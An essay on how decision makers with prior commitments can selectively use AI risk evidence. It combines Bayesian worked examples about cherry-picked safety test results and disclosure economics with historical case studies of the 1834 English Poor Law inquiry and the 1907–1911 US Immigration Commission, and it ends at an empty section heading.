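# Protecting AI risk evidence from selective use by decision makers with prior commitments

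## How evidence is selected, and what selection does to its value

Selective use of evidence means choosing which evidence to gather, report or quote according to whether it supports a view already held. The problem can arise wherever one group of people produces evidence and another acts on it. A prior commitment is a decision, public position or interest that a decision maker had before seeing the evidence. For example, a minister may have promised a policy before anyone studied whether it works, or a company may have announced a product before its safety tests finished. People with prior commitments rarely need to invent anything, because where plenty of evidence exists and some of it points each way, they can nearly always find true statements that support their view.

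The problem is acute for AI because the companies that build models also run many of the tests on them and decide how much of the results to publish. Governments that rely on those results have their own commitments to growth, national security or a promise of regulation.

### Evidence about AI risk

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI model for capabilities or tendencies that could cause harm. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht separates capabilities (what a model can do), which matter most for misuse by people, from propensities (what it is likely to do), which matter most if the model itself misbehaves. Developers evaluate their own models, and specialist testing organisations and government institutes also run evaluations. The results often appear in a system card, a document that the developer publishes alongside the model. The developer's executives use the results to decide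 whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and legislators and regulators use them to decide whether to intervene.

An incident report records a harm or near-harm involving an AI system in use or in testing. Developers, users, journalists and public agencies can write one. A report may lead regulators to open an investigation, or a company to change or withdraw a product.

A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, based on several kinds of evidence. Companies assess their own models, and governments and international panels assess the technology as a whole. Because risk assessments draw on evaluations and incident reports, any selection in that evidence carries over into the assessment, even when the assessors are honest.

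Even without selection, a good result on a safety evaluation is weaker evidence than a bad one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. A model that breaks into a computer system has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. In their example, an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer who wanted a reassuring number could have stopped at 5% and reported it truthfully.

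### Six stages at which selection can happen

Evidence passes through several hands between the first decision to look for it and the speech or press release in which somebody uses it. Selection is possible at six stages, here with an invented AI example of each:

1. Choosing the investigators: a minister who opposes regulation fills a review panel with people from AI companies.
2. Framing the question: a company asks an outside laboratory whether its model helps novices to attack computer networks, and leaves out experts.
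3. Gathering: a testing team keeps changing its method until the model passes, then stops.
4. Summarising: forty pages of mixed results become "no significant concerns" on the first page.
5. Releasing: an agency publishes the evaluation that a model passed and keeps back the one that it failed.
6. Quoting: a campaigner cites the one alarming transcript out of a thousand ordinary ones.

A rule that forces publication governs the release of evidence but does little about the stages before it. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a prosecutor who must by law report an investigation in full. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no investigation, she acquits everyone. Suppose the prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven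 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 60, of whom 30 are guilty, so the judge faces even odds and is just willing to convict. This produces twice as many convictions as a perfectly accurate investigation would, even though the judge sees the whole report and knows how the investigation worked. An AI company that chooses the test and then publishes every result can influence decisions in a similar way.

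Leicht describes pressures on real AI evaluations, both when evidence is gathered and when it is released. Developers decide which testers get access to a model and which findings to feature in the system card. This selection can favour alarming results as well as reassuring ones. A developer may be happy to feature alarming capability results because they attract attention and make a product look powerful. Testing organisations also have a reason to look for them, since reports of frightening new abilities get more attention than careful estimates of how often a model misbehaves.

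Quoting is the stage that outsiders can check most easily, because the source is usually public. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes companies that test a model on a narrow task and then claim a broad ability. For example, people cite scores on GPQA, a respected set of multiple-choice science questions, as proof of "reasoning". The brief recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Readers can use these questions to spot an inflated quotation, but not to find out that the same model did badly on a second benchmark that nobody mentioned.

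### A worked example with twenty tests

Suppose there are twenty independent tests for a dangerous behaviour. A safe model passes each test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model passes each one 30% of the time, because testers sometimes miss the behaviour. How much should one pass reassure a reader?

How much a pass should change a reader's estimate of a model's safety depends on how the reader came to hear of it. If somebody chose the test beforehand, the reader only needs to know how likely each kind of model is to pass. A safe model passes with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.30, so a pass is 0.95 / 0.30 ≈ 3.2 times as likely from a safe model. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. A reader who began at even odds should now think the model 76% likely to be safe.

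If the developer runs all twenty tests, looks at the results, and shows the reader one pass, the reader in effect learns only that the model passed at least one test of twenty. A safe model is practically certain to do that. A dangerous model fails all twenty with probability 0.70²⁰, or about 0.0008, so it passes at least one 99.9% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9992, or about 1.0008, so a reader who began at even odds should stay there. The published statement, "the model passed test 7", is the same and true in both cases.

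An opponent of the model can also select results. A safe model passes all twenty tests with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%, so 64% of the time an opponent will have at least one real failure to quote. A failure on a test chosen beforehand would be strong evidence, favouring "dangerous" by 14 to 1 (0.70 / 0.05), but a failure picked out of twenty results favours it by only about 1.6 to 1.

The damage grows with the number of tests that the person choosing could look through:

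| Tests run | Value of one picked pass (odds for "safe") | Value of one picked failure (odds for "dangerous") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.03 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.0008 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Showing the reader a little more evidence doesn't help much if the developer still chooses which results to show. Three passes on tests chosen beforehand would favour "safe" by about 32 to 1, but the best three results out of twenty favour it by only 1.04 to 1, because a dangerous model passes at least three tests 96% of the time. Requiring the developer to show ten passes out of twenty raises the odds to about 21 to 1, because a dangerous model passes that many only about one time in twenty. A full count of passes and failures is far more informative. Nineteen passes and one failure favour "safe" by more than 200 million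 to one. Thirteen passes and seven failures favour "dangerous" by about 33 to 1, although the thirteen passes might look good if reported alone.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, which is rarely true of real tests of a single model. If all twenty tests are rewordings of one question, a model that passes one will tend to pass the rest. The results then vary less, so selecting among them does less harm, but the full count is also much weaker evidence. Nobody should believe a figure of 200 million to one about an actual AI model.

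### Why silence should give bad news away, and why it often doesn't

Readers could try to protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything they aren't shown. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this is enough to make the informed party disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may be vague, so a box of ninety can be labeled "at least six". A buyer who reads "at least six" reasons that a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and got a better price, so the box must hold exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes that a box with a blank label is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

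Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version closer to the case of safety tests. A seller has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. If the buyer responds sensibly to the seller's reports, and the seller knows this, the seller conceals nothing that would matter to the buyer's decision. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the best news disclose it so that buyers don't mistake them for the rest. Silence then looks worse, so sellers with the next-best news disclose theirs too, and so on down to the worst. Grossman asked what a compulsory disclosure law would add to a law against lying, and in this setting it adds nothing. In the twenty-test example, a developer who published nineteen results would gain nothing by hiding the twentieth, because everyone would assume it was a failure.

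The argument holds only if readers know what evidence exists. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying a salesman whose number of data points nobody can check, but does not analyze that case.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers are reluctant to publish earnings forecasts even when publication would move the share price without affecting future earnings. The explanation that grew out of this work is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information to publish. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with sufficiently bad news keep quiet and pass for sellers who have no news.

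A developer can hide a failed test more easily when readers are unsure whether it ran the test. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the model is safe, and the developer reports nothing about one test from the example. If the reader knows that the developer ran the test, they can infer that the model failed, and their estimate of the chance that it is safe drops to about 7%. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran it, their estimate drops only to 38%, so a developer whose model failed does much better by saying nothing than by reporting the failure. If developers run such a test only one time in ten, silence lowers the estimate only to 48%.

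Uncertainty about the number of tests works the same way. A developer who publishes one pass may have run one test, which makes the pass worth 3.2 to 1, or twenty, which makes it worthless. A reader who thinks these equally likely should value the pass at about 1.5 to 1. That undervalues the result if the developer ran a single test and overvalues it if the developer ran twenty and hid the failures. Developers therefore gain less from being careful, which is probably the most harmful long-run effect of not knowing how many tests were run.

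### How people respond to selected evidence

Real readers are less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory disclosure game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

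*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the twenty-test situation. About half of the 414 students who took part acted as senders and the rest as receivers. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability, and its balls carried the letters A to D. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, then showed the receiver at most one ball (three in some sessions). Depending on the session, the sender chose from only as many balls as could be shown, from ten, or from fifty. The software prevented senders from showing a ball that had not been drawn. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the guess, whatever the urn's colour.

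When senders had no spare balls to choose from, they often hid bad ones, disclosing only about two-thirds of what they could. With fifty balls, they could nearly always find an A, so they hid almost nothing. Receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn and became warier when there were more. When they saw a single A that was the only ball drawn, they guessed 0.82 on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a ball picked at random. When the A came from fifty balls, they guessed 0.64, though the right answer would have been almost exactly 0.50 if every sender had shown the best ball.

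In every version of the game, Farina and colleagues found that a minority of senders refused to show flattering balls from a yellow urn, at a cost to themselves, so a displayed A did carry some information. Even after accounting for this, receivers' guesses were about ten points out of a hundred too high when senders could show one ball out of fifty. These guesses came from the second half of the session, after at least fifteen rounds in which every player had learned the true colour and seen all the balls that had been available. When senders showed three balls out of fifty, the correlation between receivers' guesses and the truth was 0.15, compared with 0.59 when senders had only three balls to begin with.

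Unlike the students guessing about urns, officials reading a system card may have expert advisers and much more at stake. But officials seldom know how many tests a company ran, which the students always knew, and they rarely find out afterwards what the company left out. On balance, the experiment probably overstates how well real readers allow for selective reporting.

Requiring senders to show as many balls as the format allowed would have changed little in the fifty-ball sessions, because senders were already doing so. Requiring them to show more helps the receiver in theory, as ten passes out of twenty did in the worked example, if the receiver has time to take it all in. Making the number of tests public addresses the problem Dye identified, and is one purpose of registering medical trials before anyone knows their results.

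Openness can also reduce how much evidence is gathered, though. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that tests a product and a regulator with a higher safety standard who may withdraw it. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop early, because further testing might produce mildly worrying results that would lead the regulator to withdraw a product the company still wants to keep. Stopping early also gives up the chance of discovering a serious danger that would have persuaded both of them to withdraw it. If the company can test in private, it keeps testing, and it reports a serious danger because it too would then want the product withdrawn. Private testing can leave both sides better off when their standards are far apart and the regulator starts out inclined to keep the product. When the standards are close together, private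 testing only helps the company to mislead the regulator.

This is a serious objection to publishing results and doing nothing else. But it depends on the company being free to decide when to stop testing, so it is much weaker where a rule fixes in advance which tests the company must run. It also assumes that the company would voluntarily withdraw a product once it knew of a serious danger, which people who distrust AI developers are likely to dispute.

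### What selective use is not

Selective evidence can mislead people without anyone lying. Every sender in the urn experiment told the truth, as the rules required, but many receivers still formed the wrong belief. Neither a law against false statements nor a fact-checker who confirms that the model did pass test 7 would prevent selective use.

Every summary leaves things out. A summary is selective if its author would have used a different rule for what to leave out had the results come out the other way. "Nineteen passes out of twenty" omits nearly everything about the tests, yet in the worked example it keeps all the information that bears on safety. "The model passed tests of cyber, chemical and biological risk" is longer but may be worthless as evidence. Selection doesn't have to be intentional, and intent is hard to prove. Someone who looks for flaws only in unwelcome studies will end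 up with a selected set while believing they are being rigorous. Researchers have tested politicians for this tendency.

A decision maker may also accept all the evidence and still decide against what it seems to recommend, because of their values. Herresthal's model includes this kind of disagreement. Suppose the company wants to keep a product that is at least 60% likely to be safe, and the regulator insists on 90%. If the tests indicate a 75% chance that the product is safe, they disagree about whether to keep it while agreeing on every fact. A minister who says "the risk is real, and the medical benefits are worth it" is also making a value judgement, and voters can argue with it because they can see it. A minister who quotes only the tests the product passed hides that judgement by making it seem that the tests settled the matter, so people who would have set a higher standard never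 learn that there was anything to object to.

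## The 1834 Poor Law inquiry in England

In February 1832 Britain's Whig government appointed a Royal Commission to investigate how parishes in England and Wales supported the poor. The government chose both the Commission's members and its subject. The Commission reported two years later and printed nearly all its evidence. Politicians and historians relied on its account of how poor relief affected recipients for more than a century, but economic historians have since rejected most of that account.

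### Poor relief before the inquiry

Under the Old Poor Law, whose main statutes dated from 1597 and 1601, every parish had to support people who could not support themselves. Each of the roughly 15,000 parishes taxed the occupiers of its land and houses to pay for this relief. Local officers called overseers decided who received relief and how much, and magistrates could overrule them. In May 1795, when bad harvests had made bread very expensive, the leading landowners of Berkshire met at Speenhamland and decreed that poor families should have a minimum income that depended on the price of bread and their size. Parishes that adopted this "bread scale" topped up labourers' wages that fell below the minimum.

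*In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) points out that later writers lumped six different policies together as "the allowance system". Besides the bread scale, these included winter unemployment pay, public works, subsidies to employers and payments for large families. As a result, people who argued about Speenhamland often had different policies in mind.

Poor relief was expensive by the standards of the time. The economic historian George Boyer reports that spending on it rose from 1.0% of GDP around 1750 to a peak of 2.7% in 1818–20. Most of the money did not go to men who could work. The Victorian Web, a reference site on the period, reports that able-bodied men made up about a fifth of those on relief and children under fifteen made up half.

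### The Commissioners and what they already believed

In 1830 farm labourers in the south of England rioted over unemployment and high prices, and broke the threshing machines that had taken much of their winter work. The riots frightened landowners and turned many of them against the existing system. The Whigs came to power soon afterwards and set up the Commission.

Nine men signed the inquiry's report. Mandler notes in *Tories and Paupers* that people usually remember only two, Edwin Chadwick and Nassau Senior, who wrote it. Senior was an Oxford economist who opposed allowances, and Chadwick was a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The others included two bishops and William Sturges Bourne, an MP who had chaired an 1817 parliamentary committee whose report on the poor laws endorsed calls to abolish them.

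Thomas Malthus influenced the Commissioners most. In 1798 he had argued that relief made poverty worse, because people who could count on the parish would marry young, have more children than they could feed, and stop working hard. He reasoned from general principles about hunger and sex, only three years after the Speenhamland decree and too soon for anyone to have measured its effects. According to Block and Somers, all the Commissioners had absorbed this argument, though they rejected Malthus's remedy of abolishing relief. They preferred to keep relief but require able-bodied people to enter a workhouse to get it.

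The government may also have made up its mind in advance. The Victorian Web cites two letters, from 1841 and 1842, in which Sir James Graham told Sir Robert Peel that the Whigs already knew what they wanted when they set up the Commission. Graham was in a position to know, as a member of the Whig cabinet in 1832, but he was writing almost ten years later and had by then joined Peel's Conservative government. The letters are good evidence of a prior commitment, but not of how detailed it was.

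### Gathering the evidence

The Commission described its method in a Statement of Proceedings at the front of its report, published as Senior's *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*. It drew up a questionnaire for rural parishes, then another for towns. The early replies showed that people had misunderstood some of the rural questions, so the Commissioners rewrote them. The final version had 53 questions.

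Rewriting the questions did not fix the problem. One question asked whether any labourers working for private employers also received an allowance from the parish, either for themselves or for their families, and if for their families, at what number of children it began. A parish that topped up every labourer's wages could answer yes, and so could one that gave only a little extra to families with four children. The Commission most wanted to condemn wage subsidies, but this question did not distinguish them from help for large families.

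Other questions were leading. Bagshaw, in *The 1832 Poor Law Commission's Answers to Rural Queries*, singles out one that asked whether farming capital in the neighbourhood was growing or shrinking, and whether the respondent attributed the change to "any cause connected with the Administration of the Poor Laws". The question did not mention the fall in wheat prices since 1813 or any other possible cause.

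Historians often write that a tenth of parishes replied, which is roughly right as the share of parishes covered. Lyle, in *Regional agricultural wage variations in early nineteenth-century England*, counts 1,152 printed rural returns, just under 8% of 15,000 parishes. The Victorian Web gives a total of 1,500 replies, or 10%, and the town returns may account for most of the difference. The parishes that replied tended to be large, and Bagshaw estimates that they held about a fifth of the population. The response rate may have been higher than a tenth, because Lyle describes the rural questionnaire as going to selected parishes, though the Victorian Web says it went to all 15,000.

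The parishes that replied were not a random sample, whatever the true response rate. Lyle found a dense cluster of returns in the south-east, where relief was most generous, and very few in Lancashire and Cheshire. Hardly any parish answered every question. Only 879 of the 1,152 gave usable answers even to the simple question about weekly wages.

Who filled in the forms mattered more than how many people did. The respondents were overseers, churchwardens, farmers, lawyers and clergymen, many of whom paid for relief or administered it. Bagshaw found just one labourer among the respondents for more than 1,200 parishes. He was John Denson of Waterbeach in Cambridgeshire, a "labouring gardener" with some elementary schooling. Many of his answers matched those of wealthier respondents, but Bagshaw notes that they often had a different slant.

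The Commission also sent assistant commissioners to the parishes. The Peel Web's *The 1832 Commission of Enquiry into the operation of the Poor Laws* reports that 26 of them visited about 3,000 parishes, starting from the hypothesis that allowances were widespread and harmful. Their instructions told them to talk to magistrates, overseers and clergymen, and allowed them to inspect the parish accounts. Block and Somers write that investigators very rarely questioned anyone who received relief. Officials could therefore describe the motives and morals of the poor with almost nobody to contradict them.

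According to Senior and the other Commissioners, the assistants worked without pay, but the Victorian Web says they received a daily allowance. The Commission had trouble finding enough suitable people, gave some assistants districts meant for two, and never managed to send anyone to South Wales. If the work was unpaid, it probably attracted men who had money and firm opinions about the poor laws.

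The Commissioners thought that the quantity of evidence made up for its faults. They conceded that every witness might be ignorant or prejudiced, but argued that with thousands of witnesses the errors would tend to "compensate one another". This is true only if the errors point in different directions, not if most of the witnesses share a prejudice. If overseers all believe that their paupers are lazy, testimony from a thousand of them is not much better evidence than testimony from ten. Similarly, twenty rewordings of one AI safety test are not twenty independent tests.

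### Printing everything, after outlining the report

The Commission was unusually conscientious in publishing its evidence. The questionnaire replies alone were so bulky that the Commissioners tried summarizing them, but they found that a summary saved little space unless they risked what they called "occasional suppression or misrepresentation". They then considered leaving out the replies they thought worthless, perhaps half the total. In the end they printed every reply, cutting only irrelevant digressions, because they were "unwilling to incur the responsibility of selection". They laid out the pages so that a reader could follow the answers to a single question from parish to parish.

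More awkwardly, the Commission admitted in the same Statement that it had prepared the outline of its report at the beginning of the 1833 session of Parliament, about when it sent its evidence to the printers in early February. The assistants had set out in August 1832, and few of their reports had arrived before January. Senior and the others wrote that all that remained was to add references to the evidence and any qualifications that a second look showed to be necessary.

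The Commissioners had probably read some of the evidence, since the questionnaire replies and some of the assistants' reports had arrived. But they explained that they needed the evidence in print because making complete use of it in manuscript was "impossible". The printers had finished less than a fifth of it when the session ended. The Commission wrote its final text from loose proofs as they arrived each week. It chose not to wait three more months for the complete set because the delay might have postponed legislation by a year.

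Most of the public encountered the evidence through a volume of extracts that circulated widely a year before the report. Early in 1833 the Home Secretary had asked for details of how various parishes ran their relief, and the Commission had invited its assistants to send the extracts they found "most instructive". The Commissioners denied having chosen the extracts themselves and insisted that they were typical of the whole. Critics also complained that the index, which the Commission's own office had compiled, contained opinions, and the Commissioners admitted that this complaint had some merit. One entry under "Accounts", for example, directs the reader to proof of the need for a general superintending authority, which the Commission went on to recommend.

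The full evidence came out too late for anyone to check the report against it before Parliament acted. Part of the appendix was still at the printers when the Commissioners presented the report, and they had left many of their page references blank. A sceptical MP who wanted to look up the source of a striking story often could not find it.

The Commission handled release better than the other five stages at which selection can happen. The government had already picked investigators who mostly agreed with one another. The questions assumed that allowances were harmful, and the witnesses came overwhelmingly from one side of the relief system. The summary was outlined before its authors could have mastered the evidence. The Commission printed every reply, but this did not add evidence from people who had never been asked.

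### A report that both sides believed

Parliament acted quickly, and the Poor Law Amendment Bill passed its second reading by 319 votes to 20 (Hazlitt, 1971, *The Poor Laws of England*). The 1834 Act grouped parishes into unions under a central authority and was meant to stop relief to able-bodied people outside the workhouse.

From the start, the economist J. R. McCulloch questioned the Commission's objectivity, and working people across the industrial north protested against the new law. But the report's main finding became widely accepted. In 1860 the Encyclopaedia Britannica still described the old system as having threatened the property of the rich and the morals of the whole nation.

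On the left, Friedrich Engels and Karl Marx also accepted that the Old Poor Law had impoverished farm workers, but they blamed employers. In their account, a farmer who paid eight shillings a week while the parish added four would soon pay seven and let the parish add five. This fit their general theory of capitalism, and Block and Somers show that historians critical of capitalism repeated it for a century.

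In their 1920s history of the poor laws, the socialist reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb wrote that the Commission's active members had "started with an overwhelming intellectual prepossession" and had made very little effort to keep bias out of their work. They also noticed that the Commission had not investigated why people were destitute. But they thought its conclusion about wage subsidies was substantially right, and they praised its inquiry as the most extensive sociological survey that anyone had yet carried out. Because they had already accepted the conclusion, they had little reason to test it against the printed returns.

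The Webbs' verdict helped the story reach Karl Polanyi, an Austro-Hungarian economic historian whose book *The Great Transformation* came out in 1944. Polanyi wanted to answer free-market economists such as Friedrich Hayek, who were using Speenhamland as a warning against all state intervention. But he accepted that the system had degraded the poor, and argued only that this happened because the law then banned trade unions. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole read part of the manuscript in 1943 and warned Polanyi by letter that he was greatly overstating how widespread Speenhamland had been, but the letter arrived after the book had gone to the publisher.

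### Blaug goes back to the returns

The first sustained challenge came from Mark Blaug, an economist then at Yale, in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963). He began by remarking that historians agreed so completely on the old system's harm that there was no need to quote any of them. He then checked their account against figures on wages and spending. If wage supplements had lowered wages, wages should have fallen in the counties that used them, but in Norfolk, Essex, Devon and five other Speenhamland counties they were higher in 1824 than in 1795.

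A year later, *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* (Blaug, 1964) analysed the Commission's own rural returns and found little support for the claim that parishes paid men to have families. Only 0.2% of parishes paid anything for a first or second child, and even those families usually had other young children. In Blaug's view, the old system had not made labourers less efficient, lowered their wages or increased the population. He described it as "a welfare state in miniature" for rural districts with too little work.

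Taylor (1969), in *The Mythology of the Old Poor Law*, praised Blaug's exposure of the 1834 evidence as a notable achievement, but pointed out that Blaug had re-examined only the five volumes of rural answers out of twelve volumes of evidence. Taylor also objected to Blaug's graphs of relief spending, which start in 1802 and so leave out much of the tenfold rise between about 1750 and 1813. Taylor was in effect accusing Blaug of choosing a convenient starting date, and the complaint about the graphs is fair. But it doesn't vindicate the Commission, since rising costs are what one would expect if rural work was disappearing.

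Later research has mostly supported Blaug. Block and Somers cite much of it. They have a position of their own, since their article ends by defending guaranteed incomes, but the studies they cite come from many historians with different outlooks. In a sample of sixteen Berkshire parishes, none used the bread scale throughout the period. In more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex, relief spending rose and fell with the price of wheat, whether or not a parish had a scale. This contradicts the Commission's claim that allowances created an ever-growing demand for relief. Farming did not collapse either. Wheat output roughly doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working on the land grew by about 8% between 1811 and 1831.

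Clark and Page (2008), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, tested the Commission's theory as a whole. Landowners ultimately bore the tax that paid for relief. If relief only moved money from landowners to the poor, cutting it by £1 should have raised land rents by £1. If it also made workers idle and discouraged investment, as the Commission believed, the same cut should have raised rents by more than £1. The 1834 Act cut relief sharply in some parishes and hardly at all in others, so Clark and Page could compare rents in the two groups.

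Across 2,207 rural parishes, they estimated that each £1 saved on relief raised rents by only about £0.25, after adjusting for enclosure, population density, the share of farm workers and county. Without those adjustments, the figure was about £1.04, which is close to a pure transfer, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest extra cost. They also looked for signs that relief had kept surplus workers in the countryside. Across nearly 7,000 parishes, cuts in relief had no clear effect on population growth over the following years. The published version, *Welfare reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2019), reports no evidence of any of the social costs that economists had alleged.

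### Where the Commission may have been right

The incentive that worried the Commission appears in its own returns, which Clark and Page used to compare wages with the income that parishes guaranteed. In 81 of 261 rural parishes, a family with three young children was entitled to at least as much as a farm labourer normally earned outside harvest time. At Stradbroke in Suffolk, the guarantee was 12.25 shillings a week and the wage was 8. On paper, such a labourer gained nothing by earning a little more. Block and Somers reply that overseers in small parishes knew who had turned down work and readily refused them relief. That is plausible, and it would explain why an incentive that looks powerful on paper had so little visible effect on output or rents.

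Counting official bread scales may also understate how common the practice was. Giles Miller, one of the respondents for Goudhurst in Kent, wrote that nobody there used the word "scale" but that "the thing exists". He said everyone knew that a man with a wife and three children could have his wages made up to 12 shillings, with more for each further child.

The Commission and Marx were probably both half right about wages. Boyer argues that farmers laid men off in winter and let the parish keep them until spring, so that neighbours who hired no labour paid part of the bill. Relief would then have been a substitute for wages, as critics said, without making anyone work less. The small rise in rents fits that explanation, because farmers who lost the subsidy would have had to pay more themselves. But Clark and Page show that towns in the south-east also paid far more relief than towns in the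 north, which a theory about farmers cannot easily explain.

Historians agree least about how relief affected population. James Huzel compared parishes and concluded that allowances affected it by keeping infants alive, not by encouraging early marriage. Boyer found that relief did raise the birth rate in the south-east, as Malthus had predicted, and Clark and Page did not test fertility. Historians agree more that the reform did harm. Green, Mesevage and colleagues estimate in *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* (2025) that the cuts after 1834 raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8–10% and shortened rural life expectancy by 2–4%. If they are right, the allowances that the Commission condemned had been saving children's lives.

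### Speenhamland in Washington

In 1969, several years after Blaug's articles appeared, President Nixon's adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan was designing the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a minimum income to poor families. That April Martin Anderson, another member of the staff, circulated a short paper of extracts from Polanyi's chapters on Speenhamland. The implied lesson was that guaranteeing incomes could end up capping wages. Nixon asked Moynihan whether Polanyi had the history right, and Moynihan's staff set out to learn what historians thought.

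This memo probably did not kill the plan, although popular retellings say it did. Nixon still proposed the plan to the country in August 1969, four months after the memo, and the House of Representatives passed it the following year. It failed in the Senate, where conservatives found it too generous and some liberals found it not generous enough. Block and Somers, whose source is Moynihan's own book about the episode, write only that the defeat came after Nixon had talked about Polanyi. They name no senator who was swayed by Speenhamland. The memo did make Nixon hesitate over the proposal because of evidence from 1834.

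Opponents of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main US welfare programme, later revived the story. Anderson quoted Polanyi at length in a 1978 book against the programme, and the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb drew explicit parallels between Speenhamland and modern welfare. In 1996 Congress ended poor families' entitlement to federal support. Block and Somers believe that such writing contributed appreciably to the change. They show that influential authors used the story and that their arguments closely resembled those of the 1830s. It is much harder to say how many votes the story changed, since Congress had many other reasons to cut welfare and many of its members had probably never heard of Speenhamland.

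### What printing the returns made possible

Blaug could check the report's account of family allowances against what parishes had reported only because the returns were printed. Other researchers have since used the returns for purposes the Commission never had in mind. Lyle mapped farm wages parish by parish, and Verdon, in *The rural labour market in the early nineteenth century*, traced the work of women and children. If the Commissioners had published only a summary, or only the replies they thought valuable, nobody could have told how far the report departed from the full returns.

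The correction took 130 years. The biggest obstacle was probably that the report's natural opponents agreed with it. Critics of capitalism had the motive and skill to attack the Commission, but its main finding suited them too. Access was also a problem. Even Blaug worked at first from a reprint of the report, and later discovered that all the reprints had left out a supplement. Most people also read a report without its appendices, which later mattered for the US Immigration Commission of 1907–1911, whose summary conflicted with much of its own data. Lyle suggests that the Poor Law data were largely unusable before modern computers, but this can be only part of the explanation, because the statistician Arthur Bowley compiled county wage tables from the same returns in 1898.

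An AI company that published every transcript from its safety tests would give critics the same opportunity, but they would take it only if they had the time, the money and a reason to doubt the company's conclusion. The transcripts would also omit any test the company had decided not to run, just as the 1834 returns omit the views of people on relief. Historians have had to recover those views from letters and petitions that the poor wrote themselves.

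## The US Immigration Commission of 1907–1911

Congress created the US Immigration Commission in February 1907. Historians usually call it the Dillingham Commission, after its chairman, Senator William P. Dillingham of Vermont. Unlike the Poor Law inquiry, which had hardly ever questioned the people it was about, the commission questioned immigrants on a larger scale than any earlier federal investigation except the census. It printed its data in full and published a dissent, but it recommended more restriction than its evidence supported, and by 1924 Congress had restricted immigration even more than the commission had recommended.

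### A commission created by deadlock

European immigration to the United States rose from about 650,000 people in 1882 to 1.2 million in 1907. The share from southern and eastern Europe rose from 13% to 81%, according to *Making Americans*, by the political scientist Desmond King. Opponents of this immigration wanted a literacy test. It would have affected Italians far more than Germans, since 47% of Italian immigrants aged fourteen or over could not read or write, compared with 5% of Germans. President Cleveland had vetoed such a test in 1897, and in 1907 Congress could not agree on another. Smithsonian magazine's *A 1911 Report Set America On a Path of Screening Out ‘Undesirable’* describes the Commission as the compromise.

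Some restrictionists thought they already had enough evidence. *Recent History of Immigration and Immigration Restriction* (1913) calls the investigation "clearly unnecessary" because congressional committees had been hearing expert witnesses on immigration since 1894. But President Theodore Roosevelt wanted an inquiry so thorough that later legislators would not need to re-examine the evidence behind its report, according to *The Immigration Problem*, by Jeremiah Jenks and W. Jett Lauck, two economists who organised much of the Commission's work.

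The Commission had nine members: three senators, three congressmen and three Roosevelt appointees, including Jenks. Restrictionists had the advantage, but the members disagreed more than the Poor Law Commissioners had. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts had led the campaign for the literacy test. *Immigration and Labor* (Hourwich, 1922) records that Congressman John Burnett of Alabama told a House committee that southern Italians were not white. On the other side, William Bennet represented Jewish Harlem in Congress and strongly supported immigrants. William Wheeler, a California businessman, cared more about Asian immigration, and the southern members wanted to know how Europeans would compare with Black workers. One of the Senate's seats on the Commission changed hands twice because its holders died, and its last holder joined less than nine months before the Commission reported.

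The Commission had a budget of $1 million and a staff of more than 300, many with advanced degrees. The staff collected data on about 3.2 million people, visited 10,206 households in seven cities, and filled 41 volumes plus an index. For the Immigration Commission's *Steerage Conditions, Importation and Harboring of Women for Immoral Purposes* (1911), agents disguised as immigrants crossed the Atlantic in the cheapest quarters of twelve ships. The historian Katherine Benton-Cohen writes in Bunk's *Not So Evident* that the members and staff believed in their own objectivity. Lodge even said in 1909 that Bennet was just as determined to get all the facts.

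### "Old" and "new" immigrants

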